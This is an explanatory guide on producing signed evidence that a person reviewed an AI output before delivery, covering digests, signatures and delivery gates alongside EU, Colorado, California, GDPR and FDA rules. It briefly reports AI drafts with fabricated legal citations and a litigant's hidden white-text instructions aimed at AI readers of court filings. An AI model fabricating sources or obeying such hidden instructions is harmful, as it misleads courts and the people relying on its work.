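# Attesting Human Review of AI Outputs Before Delivery

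## What it means to attest that a person reviewed an AI output

Review attestation is the practice of producing signed evidence that a particular person reviewed a particular AI output before it was delivered. An attestation is a statement that something happened, signed by whoever vouches for it. An AI output is any text, score, decision or proposed action from an AI system that someone will receive or that will take effect, such as a letter to a patient or a bank transfer that a software agent proposes. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, while the developer made the system. The reviewer is the person who examines the output and may approve, change or reject it.

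Deployers rely heavily on human review. It is the most commonly proposed safeguard for AI in high-stakes settings, according to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing. Some laws require human oversight, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives the EU AI Act as an example. Yet the usual phrase, "human in the loop", commits a deployer to very little. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes how regulations that exempt systems in which a person plays a role create a perverse incentive to say a system has a human in the loop and leave the person's job vague.

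### A click in the deployer's own database

If a customer disputes a decision, the deployer may answer that an employee checked the AI's work first. The evidence for this is typically "a click in a workflow tool", as Schrock puts it in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (2026), and the click is stored in a database that the operator of the approval system controls and can alter. Chueayen makes the related point in *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026) that the party whose decision is in question frequently wrote the record of it.

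The click may be genuine, but an administrator could also have added it last week, and an outsider can't tell from the database which happened. This also hurts honest deployers, who can't prove they did the review.

Even a genuine click may not show which version the person approved. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, give the invented example of an advertising agency whose client has a new marketing chief, who insists that the company never approved a tagline. The agency has chat threads, design comments and an email from the previous chief reading "looks great let's go", but nobody can match that email to a particular draft.

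The same gap had worse consequences in a real case, *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026). Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal referred a lawyer to the state bar over a petition full of false citations, including one to a case that does not exist. The lawyer explained that he normally has AI software do the research and write a first draft, then verifies every citation himself. He said he had done so this time and removed the fabrications, but then worked from the wrong version and filed the AI's original draft. The court had only his word and a document he said was the corrected petition. It held that the explanation did not excuse him.

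Karl Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner with a background in operational risk, discusses the case in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*. He argues that "human review" covers at least three separate jobs: letting the reviewer see what matters, giving them a proper way to verify it, and keeping the approval attached to whatever the organisation eventually uses. According to the lawyer's account, the last of these failed.

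### From draft to stored receipt

A system that produces better evidence than a click has to cover the whole path of the output, in this order.

1. **The AI system produces the output.** The deployer's software saves it as a file with fixed bytes, so that there is one definite thing to review.
2. **The deployer assigns a reviewer.** *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of AI agents, has the software route each request to an accountable role instead of a generic "human". It also treats the absence of an available person as a failure that needs a rule of its own, such as a substitute approver or a halt.
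3. **The reviewer examines the output.** Reading leaves no cryptographic trace.
4. **The reviewer signs a decision.** This creates the review receipt: an attestation of one review, which names the reviewer, the decision, the time and the digest (a short fingerprint) of the output. In Schrock's design a refusal carries a signature too. If the reviewer edits the text, the edited text is a new output with a new digest, and the approval has to cover that one.
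5. **The delivery gate checks the receipt.** The gate is the control that refuses to send, publish or execute an output without a valid receipt. It computes the digest of the file that is about to leave and compares it with the digest in the receipt.
6. **The deployer delivers the output,** meaning the same bytes that the gate has just checked.
7. **The deployer stores the receipt,** along with whatever an outsider would need in order to check it later.

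Suppose the Florida lawyer had signed a receipt for his corrected draft and his filing software had included such a gate. The software would have blocked the uncorrected draft because its digest didn't match the one in the receipt, even if no one had noticed the mistake.

None of this is established practice yet. Schrock's and Chueayen's documents are Internet-Drafts, working papers that expire after six months unless renewed. The one by Schrock, whose company is developing the design, is an individual submission without the standing of an internet standard. Shahid and colleagues also label their protocol a draft, fit for experiments and early pilots. The cryptography these designs use is much older and well understood.

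### Digests, canonicalization and signatures

If a letter reads only "We will not pay for the scan," changing the "t" in "not" to a "w" turns a refusal to pay into a promise to pay. A tired reader could miss the change, but comparing the digests of the two versions would reveal it.

A digest is a short string that software computes from a file's exact bytes. The usual method is SHA-256, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies. Its output is always 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the input is a sentence or a thousand pages. According to NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), it is computationally infeasible to find a message that fits a given digest, or to find two different messages with the same digest, and any change to a message will very probably change the digest. There are 2^256 possible digests, roughly a 1 followed by 77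 zeros, so an accidental match between two different files is not a practical concern.

The new digest gives no hint of how small the change was. SectigoStore's *SHA 256 Algorithm Explained by a Cyber Security Consultant* gives the digest of the text "Good morning" as

`90a90a48e23dcc51ad4a821a301e3440ffeb5e986bd69d7bf347a2ba2da23bd3`

and adding an exclamation mark to the greeting produces an entirely different string of the same length. The refusal letter behaves in the same way: the "not" version and the "now" version have unrelated digests.

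This sensitivity causes a nuisance of its own. Software often stores a decision as structured data, and the same data can take several forms:

`{"claim":"A-17","decision":"refuse"}`

`{"decision": "refuse", "claim": "A-17"}`

The two lines have the same content but different bytes, so their digests differ. Canonicalization solves this by writing data in one fixed form before anyone computes a digest. Schrock uses a published method called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, as do Shahid and colleagues. It fixes the order of the fields, the spacing and the way numbers are written. Canonicalization removes only differences of format, so changing "not" to "now" still changes the digest.

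A digest alone shows nothing about who approved the letter, since anyone can compute one. For that the reviewer needs a digital signature. As NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) explains, each signer has a pair of matching keys. The private key makes signatures and must stay secret; the public key checks them, and anyone may have it. For the letter, the steps are:

```
d = SHA-256(letter)
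r = canonical form of {reviewer, decision, time, d}
s = sign(private key, r)
```

The record *r* and the signature *s* form a minimal receipt. Somebody who later holds the letter and the receipt runs two checks. The first applies the public key to *r* and *s*, and fails if anyone has altered the record. The second recomputes the letter's digest and compares it with *d*. If someone has swapped "not" for "now" in the letter, the signature still verifies because the record is intact. Only the second check fails, so a system that skips it will accept the altered letter.

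An image of a signature is easy to copy onto a new document. Hopkins describes another case, *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated court transcripts bore a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, though she had neither transcribed nor certified them. Opposing counsel discovered this by obtaining an independent transcript, finding 39 discrepancies and contacting her. Unlike an image, a digital signature fails verification if someone copies it onto a different record.

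A signature also needs a stated meaning. In some designs, the deployer signs each output to show that it came from the deployer's system, which is useful but involves no reviewer. *ClawXiv* (2026), a design for archiving research that people write with AI, points out that a claim of authorship would be false when a person signs a text that an AI mostly wrote. The signature should instead mean that the signer has reviewed the text in its current state and approves its release. It does not cover later edits.

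### Five claims in one sentence

"A physician reviewed and approved this letter" sounds like one claim. It contains five:

1. This key signed.
2. This person held the key.
3. The approval covers these bytes.
4. The person examined them.
5. The content is right.

Cryptography can support the claims about the key and the bytes. It helps with the claim about the person only when combined with non-cryptographic checks. It cannot show that anyone examined the letter or that the letter is correct.

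A valid signature is very strong evidence that a particular key produced it. NIST's approved algorithms are designed so that nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature on a new message. But the signature doesn't show who used the key. A thief who has the key, or an assistant who borrows it to clear a backlog, can make signatures that verify just as well as the owner's.

A valid signature doesn't by itself show who held the key. NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a short web page, describes a signature as assurance that "the claimed signatory signed the information". The full standard warns that anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim that the signer was the President of the United States, so the verifier needs separate assurance of who owns the key. Putting the public key inside the receipt doesn't help, because a forger can do that too, so the August revision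 of *AI Attestation Receipts* has the verifier obtain the key by another route. The verifier also needs identity binding, the chain of checks that links a signing key or account to a particular person. Schrock leaves this outside the receipt format, and whoever runs the directory of approvers vouches for the link between a name and a human being.

A receipt improves on a click most clearly in its claim about the bytes, because the digest ties the approval to one exact file. The approval is narrow, and it should not be taken to cover other decisions about that file. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents release, distinguishes approving a document's accuracy from authorising someone to send it, and forbids reusing one approval as the other unless an explicit policy allows it.

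People approve what they see on a screen, but the signature covers the file's bytes. Schrock calls this mismatch the gravest risk in the protocol, since a reviewer can unknowingly sign something other than what the software displayed. This can happen even if no one tampers with the display. In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, which Hopkins also discusses, a litigant hid tiny white text on a white background in his court filings, mostly instructions to any AI system that might read them. A person who approved such a file would have approved text they never saw.

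A signature cannot show whether the reviewer examined the letter. Someone who studies the letter for ten minutes and someone who opens it and signs at once produce receipts that differ at most in their timestamps. Shahid and colleagues list "a human who approves without reading the artefact" among the things their protocol does not defend against, and Schrock writes that a receipt does not establish comprehension. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, separates ceremonial sign-off from substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence and the reasoning. Detecting ceremonial sign-off, or rubber-stamping, requires evidence about how reviewers behave. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) mentions the time they spend and how often they reject or correct an output.

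A valid receipt also doesn't make the content right. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), which describes a working prototype for signed outputs, limits its checks to integrity and origin and disclaims any finding that the content is safe or complies with policy. Even a diligent reviewer can miss things. In the Florida case, the court also found that the corrected petition, which the lawyer said he had checked, cited none of the controlling law, which had been settled since at least 1979. The gate would have let that petition through if it had a valid receipt.

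*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues more generally that a person who could judge a general-purpose AI's output unaided would make the system redundant, and that anyone else has to redo the analysis to verify it. That seems too strong for many outputs. Confirming that a cited case exists takes minutes, while finding it might have taken hours. But the argument fits the missing law in Florida rather well, because checking the citations in the draft would not have revealed the ones that were absent.

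### A hypothetical insurer

A health insurer is the deployer of an AI system it bought from an outside developer. The system reads claim files and drafts 400 letters a day, each telling a claimant which treatment the insurer will not pay for and why. A physician must approve each letter before the insurer sends it, and may also change or reject it. Currently, the physician clicks "approve" in the insurer's claims software, which records a user name, a claim number and the time in a database. The insurer's own staff administer that database, which holds no digest of the letter.

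## Checking whether a general AI or privacy law requires the review

The insurer already requires a physician to approve each letter under its own policy. If a law also requires the approval, it may specify who can give it and what the insurer must record.

General AI and privacy laws seldom require a person to approve an output before delivery. The clearest exception is an EU rule about biometric matches. More often, a law puts duties on automated decisions and lifts some of them if a person was properly involved. Review is then optional, but a deployer that relies on it needs evidence that it happened. Some laws also let the affected person ask for a review after the decision, which a delivery gate can't provide because the output has already been sent. Rules for particular professions and regulated industries also apply and may be stricter.

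### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's human oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are part of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as toys or lifts. Others serve purposes listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and policing.

Article 14 is mainly a design rule for the developer, whom the Act calls the provider. The system must allow people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. None of these requirements obliges anyone to review every output before it takes effect. A bank could in principle comply by having staff monitor a credit-scoring system and step in when something looks wrong.

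Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. Those logs need not show that anyone reviewed a particular output, so a deployer that wants such evidence usually has to create it separately.

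If the insurer's system operated in the EU, it might not count as high-risk. Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and on a plain reading, refusing to pay for a scan is neither. The insurer therefore shouldn't assume that Article 14 covers its letters, but it should get legal advice on the point.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet in any case. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its recitals attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of national bodies to assess compliance. They also explain why the AI literacy duty was softened. Deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient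 level of it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows additions in green and deletions in red, which is useful for checking an older compliance memo against the current wording.

### Two people for a biometric match

Suppose a camera system at a stadium compares faces in the crowd with a list of banned visitors and reports a match. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on any such match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

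The rule covers remote biometric identification, which means picking out a person from a database without their active involvement. It doesn't cover a system whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate that compares a traveller with the photo in their passport. Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are also exempt from the two-person rule where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A police force therefore has to check its national law as well as the Act.

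Article 12(3)(d) requires the system to be able to log the identity of the people who verified the result. The same paragraph requires it to log the start and end of each use, the reference database, and the input data that led to a match. Under the Act's recitals, automatic log entries may be enough to record the two verifications, and one of the two people may be the system's operator.

The Act requires names in a log but not signatures. A review receipt from each verifier, tied to the same match, would be stronger evidence than the log entries, but it wouldn't show whether the second verifier looked at the faces or just agreed with the first. The word "separately" in the Act suggests that the software shouldn't show the second verifier the first one's answer, although the Act doesn't say so explicitly.

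These provisions belong to the postponed part of the Act, so for Annex III biometric systems they start on 2 December 2027.

### When review removes the duty to label text

Article 50(4) already applies and requires a deployer to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Disclosure is not required if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A separate exception covers uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.

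A local news site that uses AI to draft reports of council meetings needs no AI label if an editor reviews each report and the publisher takes editorial responsibility. If the software posts the drafts directly, the site must label them. The site may also skip review and label every report. The exception covers only text, so an editor's approval of a deepfake video doesn't remove the duty to disclose that it is artificial. The rule doesn't cover the insurer's letters, because the insurer sends them to individual claimants and doesn't publish them.

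The Act doesn't define how thorough the review must be, and Article 50(4) doesn't require a record of it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, has a section for deployers that includes guidance on cases involving human review and editorial responsibility. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 are also relevant, and the law firm COBALT reports that they have been published.

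The code is voluntary and adds no obligations to those in the Act. It distinguishes measures the Act requires from optional ones, and a publisher should keep that distinction when turning the code into a list of records. Signing has a practical benefit, because the European Commission plans to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. The code went through three rounds of consultation, so several superseded drafts are in circulation. A publisher should take its documentation duties from the June text and the guidelines, not from a summary of a draft.

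The two conditions in Article 50(4) need separate evidence. A review receipt can show which editor approved which version of the report, but not that anyone holds editorial responsibility. Evidence of that is more likely to appear in a masthead, a contract or a company policy.

The labelling duty started on 2 August 2026. The Commission's page describes a transitional period for AI systems already on the market by then. That period ended on 2 December.

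### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's SB 26-189 replaces an AI law that the state passed in 2024. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The law covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output used to "make, guide or assist" a consequential decision about someone, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). These include decisions about hiring, lending, housing, education, health care, insurance and essential government services.

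The law's duties apply only if the output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that it is more than a de minimis factor and affects the outcome. A deployer can thus fall outside the law if its own people make most of the decision, but this is hard to prove.

In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two definitions of a de minimis factor. Under the first, the output's effect had to be trifling or incidental. Under the second, an output could count as de minimis if other relevant factors, independent of it, played a significantly larger role. The department's October draft used the second definition, which is easier for a deployer to meet.

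Both versions also contained a presumption that an AI system's output about a person, such as a score, rank or recommendation, influenced the decision if the decision maker saw it in time. The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. Matt Staney, a recruiter with 20 years in the industry, quotes the adopted wording in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026). The presumption applies to an output "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process".

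In the rules' hiring example, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the manager can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". In the second version, as Staney describes it, the manager consults only the system's ranking and hires whoever came first. That manager can't rebut the presumption.

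Both managers could truthfully say that a human made the decision, and both could have clicked the same button in the same software. The difference lies in what else they looked at. According to Staney, the evidence that can rebut the presumption includes showing that the person deciding:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI output;
- "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so;
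- had the authority to conduct their own review;
- had the relevant expertise.

Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts.

A review receipt that records only that a physician approved an AI output at 10:42 is good evidence that the physician saw the output before the decision, so it helps establish the presumption and does nothing to rebut it. To be useful in Colorado, the receipt has to show what the physician examined apart from the AI's draft.

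The insurer's system proposes which treatment to refuse, and the physician sees the proposal before deciding. If none of the law's exemptions covers the insurer, the physician would need to have studied the claim file as well as the letter. One physician handling all 400 letters in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, and the insurer would have trouble arguing that this was enough time to review a medical file independently.

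It might help to have the reviewer record a judgment before seeing the AI output. The first of the August options expressly accepted evidence that the decision maker had recorded an independent judgment before the output was available, but the second option's list left this out. Still, if a physician writes down a provisional decision from the claim file and only then opens the AI's draft, the resulting record is hard to dismiss. This may not be worth the extra labour, since it gives up much of the time the system was meant to save.

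There is also an exclusion for tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. The insurer could try to rely on this exclusion if the physician decided first and the system only worded the letter. It would not fit well if the system read the file and proposed the refusal itself.

### Review after the decision in Colorado

When a covered system has influenced an adverse decision, the deployer still has duties to the person affected, even if someone approved the output earlier. It must send the person a disclosure explaining the system's role within 30 days. Staney reports that if the person asks for more information, the deployer has 15 days to provide it. If the person asks for a human to review the decision, the deployer must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45.

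The later reviewer must be a trained person with authority to override the decision, and AI "may not assist" in the review. Taken literally, that would stop the reviewer from having a model summarise the claim file. This could be inconvenient for a deployer whose whole workflow relies on such summaries. The deployer needs a separate process for these cases, with access to the original documents.

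The right to a later review applies only to the extent that review is "commercially reasonable". The August draft presumed that review was reasonable where a decision involved a "basic human need". SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, asked in its comment letter (2026) for a definition limited to food, shelter, clothing and medical care, excluding lending. Even under that definition, the insurer's refusal to pay for a scan would seem to qualify.

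The deployer's disclosure to the person also matters. The August text of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required the disclosure to be accurate and to describe the role of any human reviewers. One sample disclosure, for a student who receives only half a scholarship, includes the statement that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". A school that sends this statement to thousands of applicants is making a factual claim to each of them and should have a record to support it.

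Under the same draft, the developer's instructions should help the deployer determine the main factors behind an output, where appropriate. A reviewer who can't find out why the system proposed a refusal will struggle to reconsider it. The insurer bought its system from an outside developer, so it should ask for those instructions before January.

*Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, a compliance guide from the security vendor Bright Defense, advises deployers to keep tool identifiers, version histories, notices and review decisions for three years. A deployer following that advice would need to keep records much longer than the six months in the EU Act.

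### Objections to the Colorado rules

The October draft rules presumed that an output had influenced a decision if the decision maker had reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that this confuses correlation with causation. A skilled reviewer who reaches the right answer independently will often agree with an accurate tool, so in his view the test "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". He also thought it weakened the incentive to have a person review anything.

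It's true that agreement alone can't show whether the score influenced the reviewer. But somebody has to bear the burden of proof, and the rejected applicant can't know what the hiring manager read. The employer knows, or could know if it kept records. I think that is a good reason for a presumption that the employer can rebut. The incentive argument then looks weaker, because the employer would rebut the presumption with a documented independent review.

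The adopted text, as Staney quotes it, mentions only that the deployer reviewed the output. It no longer mentions agreement with the outcome, but disagreement is included in the rebuttal evidence. If that is the full test, the Chamber got rid of the wording it disliked, but the presumption became broader.

In its September submission, *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, the Chamber also asked for more precision, in the form of objective indicators of meaningful human involvement, such as the authority to consider other factors and to approve, modify or reject a recommendation. The adopted list of rebuttal evidence partly meets that request. It also includes time, which is harder to demonstrate with a job description than authority is.

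Other objections were about timing. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, warned that businesses might have two months or less after the rules were settled to build their programmes, including a review function with qualified reviewers, training, access to primary evidence and documentation. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months or, failing that, staged dates. The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and he noted that such a statement doesn't bind future enforcement. Business groups made the same point about timing at the public hearing on 26 October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The complaint is fair, because deployers can't train reviewers to a standard until they have seen it, and the attorney general adopted the rules six weeks before the law takes effect.

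By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in calling for stronger rules, and its counsel, Kara Williams, testified at the hearing. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, also filed a comment. As she explains in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, she asked for records, made at the time of the decision, of what the human decision maker considered, and for reasons specific enough to challenge. An applicant who is told that the file showed four months of experience when twelve were required, rather than just that the employer considered "employment information", can check whether four is right.

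Thornhill presents these as proposals, not existing law. Even so, the contemporaneous records she asks for are much the same as the evidence the employer needs for a rebuttal. The employer would use them to show that the manager did more than read a score, and the applicant would use them to find out what the manager got wrong.

### The pause in enforcement

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court order appears to prevent Colorado from enforcing it for now. xAI had challenged the earlier 2024 law, and on 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge barred enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's forthcoming request for a preliminary injunction. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* quotes the order, which gives xAI 28 days to file the request after the final adoption of rules under the 2024 law or any law replacing it.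 That wording suggests the pause carries over to SB 26-189, and Staney reads it that way.

If 19 November counts as the date of final adoption, xAI has until 17 December to file. Whether it counts is uncertain, because Staney wrote on 3 December that the rules were adopted but not yet final. The court will need time to rule after the filing, so the pause will very likely last into 2027.

Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order delays investigations and also protects deployers from penalties for alleged violations during the pause. Even after the pause, only the attorney general can enforce the law, deployers have 60 days to cure a violation, and the law creates no new private right to sue. A deployer that ignored the rules in January would therefore take a fairly small legal risk. It would have more trouble if enforcement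 began before it had trained its reviewers to record what they looked at.

### California's test for human involvement

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover fewer organisations than Colorado's law. They apply to a business only if it has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

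The regulations apply when a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement requires the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A manager who always follows the score without knowing what it measures fails the first part, regardless of seniority. A junior employee who studies the whole file but is only allowed to forward the result fails the last. In both cases, the business is using automated decision-making in the legal sense, even though a person clicked "approve".

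A business that passes the test has no duties under these rules. A business that fails it must give notice before using the system and explain its decisions on request. Unless an exception applies, such as the one for certain hiring and admission tools, it must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. As in Colorado, human review can take the system out of scope if it happens before the decision, or serve as a remedy afterward.

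California makes its three-part test part of the definition, while Colorado presumes that a score influenced the decision as soon as the decision maker sees it. A national employer could therefore run one hiring process that falls outside California's rules but is presumed to fall under Colorado's. It would be sensible for the employer to design its records for Colorado, because evidence of independent review, authority and expertise would also meet most of California's test. Colorado's list of covered fields includes insurance, but California's does not, so in California the insurer would have to check whether its refusals count as decisions about health care services.

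SB 947 is a separate California bill on automated systems in discipline and dismissal. It follows SB 7, which the legislature passed in 2025 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 7 would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relied mainly on such a system would have needed a person to review its output and gather other relevant information, such as the worker's personnel file and supervisors' evaluations. SB 7 was stricter than the privacy regulations because it would have required this review before the decision. Employers should check the current text and status of SB 947 on the legislature's website before designing a process around it, because its terms may differ from those of SB 7.

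### Article 22 of the GDPR and its UK successor

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It permits such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person may demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

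Whether the rule applies depends on whether the decision is "solely" automated. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the system's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated. The guidelines also say the deployer should record, in its data protection impact assessment, how far people are involved and at what stage. That record describes the process as a whole, so it isn't evidence about any single decision.

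A company doesn't avoid the rule by buying a score from another company. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. They let deployers automate more decisions, except those that rely on sensitive data such as health records. The statute itself now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging this, the deployer must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers may make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

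### The laws compared

| Law | Trigger | Who reviews | Before or after delivery | Record | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk system | Trained, competent people with authority | Oversight during use; no general duty to approve each output | Automatic logs, kept at least six months | Applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
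| EU AI Act, Articles 14(5) and 12(3)(d) | Acting on a remote biometric match, with exceptions | At least two competent people, separately | Before any action | Identity of the verifiers, plus use times, database and matched input | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Publishing AI text on matters of public interest without a label | A human reviewer or editor; someone must also hold editorial responsibility | Before publication | None set by the article; consult the final code and guidelines | In force since 2 August 2026 |
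| Colorado SB 26-189, rebutting the presumption | The decision maker sees a score, rank or recommendation about a person | Someone with time, authority and expertise | Before the decision; optional | Evidence of independent review of other substantial information | Rules adopted 19 November; law starts 1 January 2027; enforcement paused |
| Colorado SB 26-189, later review | A person requests review of an adverse decision | A trained person who can override it, without AI assistance | After; confirm within 10 days, finish within 45 | Review decisions and notices, for three years according to Bright Defense | As above |
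| California privacy regulations | A significant decision without human involvement | Someone who understands the output, analyses all relevant information and can change the decision | Before, to stay out of scope; after, on appeal | Evidence for each part of the test, as a precaution | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Automated systems in discipline or dismissal | Depends on the current text | Depends on the current text | Depends on the current text | Check with the legislature |
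| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects | Someone with authority and competence to change it | Before, to avoid the restriction; after, on request | Degree and stage of human involvement, in the impact assessment | In force |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Someone whose involvement is meaningful | Before, to stay out of scope; after, on request | Evidence of meaningful involvement, as a precaution | In force since February 2026 |

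## Checking whether a named professional must approve the output

General AI and privacy laws mostly let a deployer decide whether anyone reviews an output before delivery. Older rules in drug manufacturing, securities, litigation and health insurance require approval by a person with a particular licence, registration or role, and most also require a record of who that person was. Regulators and courts have largely applied these rules to AI without changing them. A deployer should therefore ask who would have to approve the document if an employee had written it, because using AI rarely removes that requirement.

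### Unreviewed drug records at Purolea

In October 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs. The company told inspectors that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its product specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each drug.

Under 21 CFR 211.22(c), a drug manufacturer's quality control unit is responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The regulation doesn't mention AI. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), an FDA warning letter dated 2 April, cites the company under this regulation for failing to review such documents.

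Purolea had also distributed drugs without process validation, the work that shows a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. The company said it hadn't known about this requirement because its AI agent never mentioned it. Careful proofreading wouldn't have revealed the gap, as with the law missing from the Florida petition. To catch it, the reviewer has to already know what a manufacturer must do, which is a good reason to give the job to a quality unit and not to whoever is free.

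If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent. The letter doesn't specify what form that clearance must take, but for master production records, 21 CFR 211.186 requires one person to prepare, date and sign the record and a second person to independently check, date and sign it. A company still needs both people if an agent writes the first draft.

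Purolea had already stopped making drugs when FDA sent the letter. AI was only one of the problems. Inspectors had also seen insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. Warning letters don't impose fines, but this one mentions seizure and injunction as possible next steps. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts it as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. An attorney quoted by Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, said the letter doesn't mean FDA is against AI. The instructions for resuming production support that reading.

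### Electronic signatures under 21 CFR Part 11

The FDA accepts electronic signatures in place of handwritten ones if the company follows 21 CFR Part 11. The current text is *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997) in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Part 11 applies to records that FDA rules require, so it doesn't cover the insurer's letters, but it is still a useful model for designing a review record.

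Under section 11.50, a signed record must clearly show:

- the signer's printed name;
- the date and time of signing;
- the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship.

All three must also appear wherever a person can read the record, including on screen or in print. A company can't store the meaning in a database column that only its administrators see. For an AI-written procedure, the stated meaning would normally be approval, not authorship.

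Section 11.70 sets a modest standard. It requires a signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can cut out, copy or transfer the signature to falsify a record "by ordinary means". A database that stores the signature's ID next to the record's ID might stop ordinary users from moving the signature, but an administrator could probably still move it. A digital signature over the record's digest gives a stronger link.

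Part 11 doesn't generally require a cryptographic digital signature. It defines an electronic signature as any symbol or series of symbols that a person adopts as the legal equivalent of a handwritten signature, and treats digital signatures as one kind. It calls for additional measures, such as encryption and digital signature standards, in "open" systems, where the people responsible for the records don't control access.

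A company must also verify someone's identity before assigning them a signature, and may never reassign it to anyone else. A signature that doesn't use biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user code and a password. During one continuous session, the signer enters all of them the first time and at least one for each later signature. The company must ensure that using another person's signature would take at least two people working together.

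The software must keep a time-stamped audit trail in which changes don't obscure earlier entries. It must check that each signer has the authority to sign and, where appropriate, enforce the order of steps. A manufacturer could use the enforced order as a kind of delivery gate, so that a procedure can't take effect until the quality unit has approved it.

The insurer's click would do poorly against this list. It ties the approval to a claim number rather than to the letter, so if someone replaced the letter, the approval would appear to cover the replacement.

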